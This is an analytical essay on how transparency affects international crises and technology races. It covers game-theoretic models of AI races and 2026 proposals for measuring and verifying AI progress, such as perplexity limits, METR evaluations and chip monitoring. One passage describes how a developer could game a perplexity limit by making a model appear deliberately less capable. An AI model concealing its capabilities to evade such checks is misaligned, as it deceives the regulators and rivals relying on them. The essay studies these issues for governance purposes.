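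Finel and Lord use the war of June 1967 as an example of an opaque state misreading an open one. Egypt could follow Israel's politics closely. The press emphasised the most belligerent Israeli statements but also reported that Israelis were divided about how to respond. Finel and Lord write that Nasser could "see whatever he wanted" in so much material, and he decided that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. In 1956 he had watched another divided democracy abandon its war, but Israel was about to attack. If Israel attacked partly to protect its reactor at Dimona, as some argue, the war had a further cause that a better reading of the newspapers would not have removed.

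In the Fashoda crisis of 1898, a small French expedition occupied a fort on the Upper Nile, in territory that Britain claimed, and a larger British force arrived to demand that it leave. Both states were open, and newspapers in each country printed unauthorised views, played up threats and played down conciliatory remarks. Finel and Lord think that without transparency the crisis might never have happened, or might have ended sooner and with less bitterness. The leaders avoided war by continuing to talk in secret, and France accepted a humiliating retreat.

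Schultz cites contemporaries who thought the British government had tied its own hands in this crisis by publishing its uncompromising letters to France. Snyder and Borghard reply that the British public was already furious and that the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was more flexible than his cabinet. He published the letters only after hard-liners had pressed him to stand firm. This order of events fits Finel and Lord's account better than audience-cost theory, because publicity first pushed Salisbury towards a confrontation and only later made his position believable. Britain's much stronger navy also gave France a good reason to leave.

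Seven cases can show that a mechanism exists, but not how often openness does more harm than good. Finel and Lord chose disputes that had already become crises, so any quarrel that openness settled early is missing. Suppose open and closed states each have 100 quarrels. Among the open states, 20 quarrels become crises and 5 end in war. Among the closed states, 50 become crises and 10 end in war. Someone who studied only the crises would find war in 25% of the open cases and 20% of the closed ones, and might blame openness even though the open states fought half as many wars.

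The cases also depend on judgments that are hard to check, such as whether both sides really wanted peace and what would have happened without a free press. Lord wrote that transparency is, on balance, good for international politics, but that some wars come from conflicting aims that better information only makes clearer. She also suggested that peace may lead to transparency rather than the other way round. If so, governments might become secretive again just when openness would be most useful, which is roughly what happened with Open Skies.

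### Press freedom and military disputes

Statistical studies include the quiet years that Finel and Lord left out. Choi and James (2007), in *Media Openness, Democracy and Militarized Interstate Disputes*, examined pairs of states from 1950 to 1992 and found that open media strongly reduced both militarised disputes and fatal ones.

Democracies rarely fight each other, and a free press may help to explain why. Van Belle (1997), in *Press Freedom and the Democratic Peace*, suggests that press freedom affects how much a leader can gain from a confrontation. When a democracy confronts a dictatorship, its journalists distrust the dictator, so its own leader dominates the news and can gain support by being tough. When it confronts another country with a free press, its journalists treat the foreign leader as a legitimate source and report both sides, so its own leader has less to gain.

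It is hard to tell whether a free press is the reason these states have fewer disputes with each other. Potter and Baum (2010) note that democracy and press freedom coincide almost perfectly, since many autocracies hold elections but few tolerate critical journalists. States with free media are also usually richer, and many of them were American allies during the years that Choi and James studied. Democracy, wealth or the alliances could each reduce disputes between them.

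Philip Potter and Matthew Baum's later work partly avoids the problem by comparing democracies with each other. *Looking for Audience Costs in all the Wrong Places* argues that voters can restrain a leader only if strong opposition parties expose foreign policy mistakes and the public has access to the media that report them. The number of parties depends largely on the electoral system. Potter and Baum found that leaders in countries meeting both conditions had more success with their threats, and that their foreign opponents were less likely to answer a dispute with force. This supports Slantchev's claim that democracies differ in this respect. Foreign opponents may also yield because such countries choose their disputes more carefully.

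A report published by the OSCE overstates the case when it calls media freedom necessary for the peaceful resolution of conflicts. China and the Soviet Union, neither of which had a free press, fought along their border in 1969 but avoided a wider war. The case studies and the statistics are compatible if openness prevents many disputes from becoming serious but makes some of the remaining crises harder to manage.

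### India and Pakistan in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India accused Pakistan of supporting the attackers, and Pakistan denied it. Two days later India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, switched to English at a public rally and promised to "identify, track and punish every terrorist and their backers". India's main opposition party said it would support whatever action the government took.

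By Schultz's reasoning, this threat was about as believable as a democracy's can be, and Pakistan did believe it. On 30 April its information minister said he had credible intelligence of an Indian strike within 24 to 36 hours. But the threat did not produce a settlement, as Pakistan could not admit responsibility without humiliating itself and its own leaders had publicly promised to retaliate. India attacked nine sites on 7 May, and the two nuclear-armed states exchanged air, drone and missile strikes until 10 May. It is also hard to say whether Modi's promise tied his hands, because many Indians wanted retaliation before he spoke.

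The news coverage was often false. On the night of 8 May, Indian television channels falsely reported that the navy had attacked the port of Karachi and that Indian troops were entering Pakistani cities. According to The Washington Post, an Indian journalist received a message from the state broadcaster falsely saying that Pakistan's army chief had been arrested in a coup, and the story quickly spread to major channels. Pakistani accounts, including an official one, presented video game footage as real combat. A fake video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft.

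Pakistan's commanders could see that Karachi was intact, so the false reports misled Indian viewers far more than the Pakistani government. Confusing statements about decisions were more dangerous, because the other side could not check them. On 10 May Pakistan's military said that the prime minister had called a meeting of the body that controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said on television that no such meeting had taken place or was planned. Indian and American officials had to decide which statement reflected Pakistan's intentions.

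Each government tried to control what people saw. The social media company X said that India had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts, including those of news organisations. Pakistan had blocked X for more than a year but restored access on the day of the first strikes, which let its supporters join the argument.

The fighting stopped after American officials spoke to both governments and the two armies' directors of military operations agreed terms by telephone. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either side did. Many Indians were angry, and the foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, who had only announced the decision, received such severe online abuse that he locked his X account. Modi then told Indians that India had only paused its operations, while Pakistan celebrated a victory and promoted its army chief to field marshal.

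India did not admit losing any aircraft until 31 May, when its most senior officer, General Anil Chauhan, confirmed losses in interviews in Singapore without giving a number. Pakistan had claimed that it shot down five Indian jets on the first day, so India's silence kept the facts mainly from Indians. This may have reduced the pressure on Modi to avenge the losses while the fighting continued. If so, it gave him some of the protection that Kurizaki describes, although Indian officials may only have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

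## Races for a new and dangerous technology

In the disputes described so far, the main danger was that one state would attack another. When states race to build something nobody has built before, haste can cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner. In such a race, information about a rival's progress affects how careful each side is, as well as how afraid it is.

A known weapon usually brings a gradual advantage. If one side builds 50 more missiles, the balance shifts a little and the governments can keep bargaining. In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) study races in which the first to finish may gain a large and sudden advantage. They see little sense in treating such an advantage as something two states could divide, as the bargaining models do.

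The danger also differs, because it comes from accidents with the technology itself. In an earlier version of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues mention the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet biological weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which killed dozens of people (they misdate it to 1982). A state has more control over this kind of danger than over the outbreak of war, because it can slow its own research or test more thoroughly. But caution takes time and money, so a careful state is more likely to lose the race.

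### A race that the best performer always wins

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful artificial intelligence. They noted that the model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest performance always wins. The winner's technology works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

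Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much worse the team considers a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can draw level by cutting its own safety to *s* − *Δ*. Winning this way is worth *s* − *Δ* to the laggard, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can be careful up to the point where these are equal:

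*s* − *Δ* = (1 − *e*) × *s*, so *s* = *Δ* ÷ *e*

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1. The table shows the result for an enmity of 0.9.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | None |

In the middle row, the laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.05 to catch up, which would give it a 5% chance of success. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.05 to the laggard, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety. If enmity were 0.45, the leader could be completely safe with the same lead.

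### How much each side knows

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others. If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, two teams choose safety of *x* ÷ (1 + *e*). If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose *µ* ÷ 2*e*. Safety is again at most 1 in both cases. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
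|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 44% | 65% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 1.44 | 20% | 49% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0% | 13% | 27% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that danger rises as teams learn more about each other. The table only partly supports this. Teams that know nothing are always the safest, but public knowledge is less dangerous than private knowledge in the first two rows and more dangerous only in the last. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that public knowledge can be safer when enmity and *µ* are both low.

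This is because, when capabilities are private, a team takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks if its rival is close behind, however strong both are. As *µ* grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are closely matched.

Teams are safest when they know nothing, even about their own strength. A team that learns it is weak will seldom win, so it seldom suffers from the danger it creates by cutting corners. A team that learns it is strong becomes more careful, but its extra caution brings its performance closer to that of weaker teams. With enmity at 0.9, the range of possible performance shrinks by more than half, so a small cut in safety lets a team overtake about twice as many possible rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that knowing nothing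 is never riskier than private knowledge, even when the best performer does not always win.

Governments cannot easily make use of this result, because secrecy hides a programme from rivals but the state that runs it still learns how well it is going. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were in fact close to complete ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work. A state that has made some progress knows more than that, so its practical choice is whether to keep its knowledge private or make it public.

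Adding competitors usually increases the danger. With *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, going from two teams to five raises it from 20% to 68% when no team knows any team's capabilities. In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), dividing an industry among more firms similarly shifts its resources towards speed.

### When a small lead does not guarantee victory

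Real research involves luck, and a slightly weaker team sometimes finishes first. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add decisiveness, *m*, which measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. For two states, the leader's chance is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in performance))

If the lead is 0.2, the leader's chance of winning is 55% when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. The earlier model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

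Low decisiveness makes states more careful, because cutting corners gains them little. Two states that know they are exactly equal choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (*m* × *e*), capped at 1, where *m* is decisiveness and *e* is enmity. With enmity at 0.9, they are completely safe when *m* is 2, but the chance of disaster is 63% when *m* is 6 and 78% when *m* is 10. In the earlier model, two exactly equal rivals are certain to cause a disaster.

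When capabilities become public, rivals may discover that they are far apart, in which case the laggard has little reason to take risks and the leader can be careful. If they discover that they are close, both cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness (*m*), or how much a small lead matters, is high. In their simulation, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and riskier when it is above. When decisiveness falls, closely matched rivals who can see each other quickly become more careful, because a tiny lead matters less. Rivals who cannot see each other expect a larger gap on average, so they change their behaviour more slowly.

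The figure of 6 comes from a simulation that uses a single pair of values, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, so it is not a general threshold. At these values, the fully decisive model gives the same danger for private and public knowledge, as the third row of the table shows. The extra danger from openness therefore appears above 6 but fades as *m* becomes very large. In the first row, where enmity is lower, public knowledge is safer even in a fully decisive race. In these models, openness does harm only when decisiveness is high, and not always then.

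The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. A loser may test dangerous prototypes too, so Emery-Xu and colleagues tried versions in which the risk depends on both states' safety. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less careful. If both states' safety matters equally, the danger in the third row rises from 20% to 56% when neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities.

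Enmity increases danger in every version. Enmity can be high because the states are old enemies or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

The paper lists several simplifications. In its model, states cannot choose whether to disclose their progress, and they cannot spy on each other, stay out of the race or make agreements. Decisiveness also stays fixed, although it probably rises as a technology gets closer to working.

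### Sputnik, South Africa and the Manhattan Project

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their predictions with one historical case for each combination of information and distance:

| | Small gap with a capable leader | Large gap with a capable leader |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities private** | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | ICBM race: high risk |
| **Capabilities public** | Space race: high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: low risk |

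Before the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the American and Soviet governments each knew that the other had a satellite programme, but Washington underestimated Soviet progress and Eisenhower did not treat speed as a priority. After the launch, he gave priority to the delayed Vanguard satellite project. An American launch failed in December, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit in January 1958. Publicly showing that the gap was narrow seems to have made Washington hurry.

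It is less clear that Sputnik increased the danger for everyone, because a failed satellite launch mainly hurts the country that attempted it. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that the space race was less risky than many others, and they cite the 1986 *Challenger* disaster. The Soviet Union also launched Sputnik on a rocket much like its first ICBM. The table therefore counts the same American government as knowing that it was slightly behind in one race while wrongly believing, in the same period, that it was far behind in another. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American missile build-up, but the United States kept expanding its Minuteman force after satellites had disproved the missile gap.

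South Africa worked on nuclear weapons from 1971 and put secrecy ahead of speed. It assembled its first weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990. The United States was suspicious and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to it, but the secret programme did not start a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that rivals did not race because they did not know how far behind they were. But none of South Africa's neighbours had a comparable programme to speed up, and the two superpowers, which opposed its programme, were decades ahead. Secrecy more plausibly helped South Africa avoid punishment than prevented a race.

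The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb, is their example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American government could forecast how long the work would take, and by 1944 the project was costing 0.4% of national output. The first test, Trinity, went ahead although the physicist Edward Teller had feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

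The order of events fits the theory, but the Trinity test does not fit well. The physicists had considered the risk of such a disaster and calculated that it was very unlikely. Germany had also surrendered in May 1945, two months before the test. In a note to the 2023 version, Emery-Xu and colleagues mention Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose. Fear of a German bomb explains the project's start better than the risks it took at the end. In 1947 Albert Einstein said he would not have helped to start the work if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

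The treaty case has a similar problem. Argentina and Brazil could have built nuclear weapons but did not, and Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this partly to the two states' known distance from the nuclear powers. But the treaty also offered technology in return for restraint, and states that broke the rules risked punishment. The four cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one case for each prediction, and they measured neither decisiveness nor the chance of an accident.

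### The frustrated laggard

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a wider gap is not always safer when states can wait for safer technology, though it always is in the fully decisive model. In the paper's model, two states gain knowledge over time and know each other's progress. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely.

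Suppose one state is slightly behind. It can match the leader's weaker version of the technology only by deploying the most powerful version it can build, which it barely understands. In one example, each attempt has an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If the state catches up, it can deploy something equally powerful with a 1% chance of disaster. A state that is behind, strongly wants to avoid losing and has a fair chance of winning may accept the 11% risk, so the race becomes safer once it catches up.

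The danger depends on enmity multiplied by how well the laggard's best version works. If the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. If it is moderate, the laggard does not deploy unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous than an unequal one. If it is high, the laggard gambles, and an unequal race is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner who gives up when far behind, but who may win by taking a short cut when a little less far behind.

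A large gap between rivals is therefore reassuring only if the laggard has no realistic chance of winning. A disclosure showing that a state is behind, but not hopelessly, can lead that state to take greater risks. Stafford and colleagues also warn that leaks can turn a hopeless laggard into a capable one, because espionage reveals how to build a technology as well as how far a rival has got.

The model also implies that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. In an example with low enmity, states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%, and hold it back if the chance is above about 20%. Research that cuts the chance from 21% to 16% could therefore lead states to deploy a version they would have held back, making a disaster more likely overall. This happens less often when enmity is high, because hostile states are already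 willing to deploy dangerous versions.

One remedy is a pact in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. Stafford and Trager (2022) model such a pact in *The IAEA Solution* and find that, when the prize for finishing first is large, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

### An experiment on falling behind

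In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a two-player race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round.

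The results did not support the study's main preregistered predictions. Players made about as many unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices.

In further analysis, the odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were roughly 80% higher if their opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to be less safe than those who were ahead, which resembles Stafford and colleagues' frustrated laggard. However, the effect of position is less certain than the paper's title suggests, because it was only barely statistically significant, and only in an analysis that also accounted for each player's first move.

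The experiment does not test Emery-Xu and colleagues' main result, because it did not compare players who could see their rival's progress with players who could not. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it. A disaster that hurt everyone might make people more careful, or it might encourage them to get ahead of a reckless rival before the rival caused one.

### Races in which rivals can hold back together

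In the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues, each competitor chooses its level of safety only once. If rivals can watch each other over time, each can hold back for as long as the others do.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause, and suggest that the results might also apply to states. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and there is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of it. Once a firm does, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may happen at any time. A firm may hold back because it expects its rival to start racing otherwise. If firms can hide their newest models for a while, this threat is weaker, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts.

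Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 20% a year and cuts its rival's by 10%. Safety advances at half that speed, and firms discount future profits by 30% a year. The danger is the same however far a firm gets ahead of safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy then matters only at middling levels of danger:

| Yearly danger of disaster once a firm is ahead of safety | Can firms hold back together? |
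|---|---|
| Below 5% | No, even if each sees the other's progress almost at once |
| 6% | Yes, if each can hide its progress for no more than about 10 months |
| 9% | Yes, if each can hide its progress for no more than about six years |
| 10% or more | Yes, however long each can hide its progress |

Even where holding back is possible, the firms may end up racing, because each may expect the other to race.

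This result gives openness a benefit that the earlier models left out, but it doesn't contradict them, since rivals who choose only once cannot reward each other's restraint. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which firms race, even when they expect racing to leave them worse off. The two models differ mainly in how much is left for the firm that comes second. In the 2025 model the winner takes almost the entire prize, while both of Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep earning if they hold back.

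Faster information can also do harm. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study firms that can stop permanently, but whose rivals learn of this only after a delay. Each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. When news is slow, two firms that trust each other enough may stop at the same time, because waiting for confirmation is dangerous. Faster news makes waiting less dangerous, so each firm prefers to keep going until it sees the other stop.

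In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can still stop together if news of each other's actions takes more than about 2.3 periods on average to arrive. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they race until disaster strikes. Below about 0.6, a firm does better by stopping first, because a willing rival will soon see this and follow. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore end restraint that a larger improvement would restore.

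## What the findings imply for visibility into AI progress

AI companies rarely publish measurements of how fast their work is progressing. In autumn 2026, two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, began to do so, and both said they wanted the industry to agree on how fast to go.

Little research on rivalry and disclosure concerns AI. Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues drew conclusions about AI from models of AI races, and the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe did so by applying their theory of arms control. Jervis, Fearon, and Coe and Vaynman wrote about states and weapons. Applying the findings of this second group to AI companies, or to governments competing over AI, is an inference, and there are hardly any cases to test it on.

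### What outsiders can measure

The best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model with a one-hour time horizon completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that the time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

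METR's time horizon is based on tasks whose answers a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also tried work that needs judgment. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A rival who saw only the time horizon would overestimate how close AI is to choosing its own research directions.

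Public models also lag behind the ones that companies use internally, which outsiders can study only by invitation. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and that much of the gain probably came from AI itself. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

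METR also read a private version of Anthropic's risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An outsider with access can therefore reach a more worrying conclusion than the company did.

Readers cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial form of the transparency–security trade-off. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its findings depended on it. Gilpatric also announced a conclusion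 without showing the evidence in 1961, but he spoke for one of the rivals. METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts access to their models.

### The perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of 13 of the company's models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text, so a lower score is better. A model that gave every correct next piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

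Pachocki wanted developers to adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet an agreed milestone. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from the new data that the logarithm of OpenAI's perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that OpenAI's method of measuring perplexity may have produced this pattern. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits using a small amount of test data.

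OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed shared limits on 30 November. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that their post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Perplexity is measured before that stage, so models with similar perplexity can differ widely in capability.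 *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss, another way of expressing perplexity, but scored 127 and 149 for capability. A limit on perplexity alone would resemble SALT I, which restricted missile silos but left both sides free to put more warheads on each missile.

The limit would forbid low scores, so a company could cheat by making its model look worse than it was. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to text that does appear. Auditors would notice that trick, but a smaller one could work. A company could train its model to give one piece of text in every thousand a probability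 of 10⁻⁴³. If OpenAI's figures use natural logarithms, this would add about 0.1 to the model's score and hide more than seven months of progress at the recent rate.

### When military and civilian uses look alike

Rivals would need a way to check any limit on AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that whether they can do so depends partly on the technology itself. Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so this alone cannot explain why states limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe look instead at two properties of the technology.

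Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions develop along different paths, how states deploy it, and how quickly a civilian version can become a weapon. When the uses look alike, rivals need more monitoring to detect cheating.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses are highly integrated. An inspector who visits a factory for such a technology sees much that is unrelated to the agreement, including weak points in other weapons and private firms' trade secrets.

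| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses look different** | Best prospects. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects, because inspections reveal too much. Example: warships, which rivals watched with their own intelligence |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Modest prospects, because cheating is hard to see. Example: nuclear material, which inspectors check | "Dead zone" with the worst prospects. Examples: cyber weapons, drones |

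Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 weapon technologies, which produced 29 cases because some changed category over time. Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States agreed to limit only one of these, biotechnology, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that destroy satellites. Spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Moscow wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that existing space systems made a comprehensive ban impossible to verify, and that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk" by revealing secrets.

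Nuclear technology is just as ambiguous, since the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But few other activities depend on it, so inspectors at the plant learn little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials even saw an advantage in inspections, because they would show Moscow that the country was not building a bomb.

The theory also offers another reason why the missile freeze of 1964 failed and SALT I succeeded. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched its space rockets and its missiles from similar pads. By the end of the decade it was putting the missiles in silos, and American analysts could tell the two apart. Coe and Vaynman had earlier credited better satellites, but these would have helped less if the launch sites had still looked the same.

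Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would therefore need access to a system's inner workings, which states would refuse because AI will be part of so many other weapons and products. They call the obstacles to controlling AI "insurmountable" and suggest that states agree on rules for how they behave instead of limits on what they build. Rivals can observe an AI system's attack more easily than the system's development, but they can respond only after the damage.

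Their evidence for AI is weaker than this confident language suggests. AI is not among the 24 technologies, and their selection rules would probably have excluded it. They left out technologies, such as electricity, that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of this kind. They note that states have never limited the excluded technologies, but think one reason is that states had little to gain from limits. States may have more to gain from limiting AI if the danger is an accident that harms everyone.

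The theory also concerns limits on military uses of AI. A rule that covered every model above a certain size would not require anyone to tell military models from civilian ones. For a similar reason, states can monitor the production of nuclear material more easily than the assembly of bombs. Such a rule would not remove the fear of what inspectors would learn.

### Checking an agreement without exposing the research

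Several proposals are designed to limit what inspectors would learn. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with rules on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips, while keeping that work confidential. They include security features built into the chips, separate devices that monitor them, and protection for whistleblowers. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory under the INF Treaty, the devices would check one thing and reveal little else. Baker and colleagues warn that nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools.

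Monitoring chips would be less intrusive than monitoring perplexity. Larsen and colleagues write that auditors checking a perplexity limit would have to read a company's training algorithms and data, and perhaps train its models further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. These are the secrets that companies most want to protect. Even then, it might be unclear whether a change in training method, such as having models predict several pieces of text at once, counted as gaming the limit.

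Chip counts are easier to verify but reveal less about progress. A METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes thinks much of the recent acceleration came from using computing power more efficiently. A company could stay within a chip limit and still improve its models quickly.

Under any limit, companies would also go on discovering better methods that they were not allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues point out that thieves could steal these methods, or a company leaving the agreement could use them to catch up fast. The United States and Russia have a similar problem with warheads in storage. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development for a while and the industry could improve the limit later.

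Another approach is to give trusted outsiders access to confidential information. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices and report incidents. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar access as a principle for legislation. This could work for evaluators and companies in the same country. It is hard to imagine the US government, which backed away from "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the 1980s, giving Chinese evaluators the same access.

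### Who would learn what

The effect of making AI progress visible depends on who sees it and what they see. The table applies mechanisms from research on states to four kinds of information, and all of its entries are inferences.

| Information | How it could calm rivals | How it could inflame them |
|---|---|---|
| What models can do | Corrects an exaggerated fear of a rival's lead | Reveals that the race is close, or that a feat is possible |
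| How much AI speeds up AI research | Gives warning while there is still time to agree on limits | Suggests that the leader will soon be out of reach |
| Computing power | Allows each side to check limits without seeing the research | Shows an attacker which data centres matter |
| Safety practice | Shows that a rival is not cutting corners | Tells a reckless rival that a careful one is moving slowly |

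The public can press companies to be careful only if it can judge their claims. In Slantchev's model, voters learn little from a government or its opponents and more from an independent press. METR has a similar role for AI, so the redactions make it harder for the public to judge what companies say. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was assessing it, so investors as well as voters had an interest in what METR found.

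Regulators can receive information that companies will not publish. Confidential reports avoid most of the dangers in the table as long as nobody leaks them, but they do not reassure rivals, who cannot see them. A regulator could announce its conclusion and keep the evidence private, but rivals would then have to trust it.

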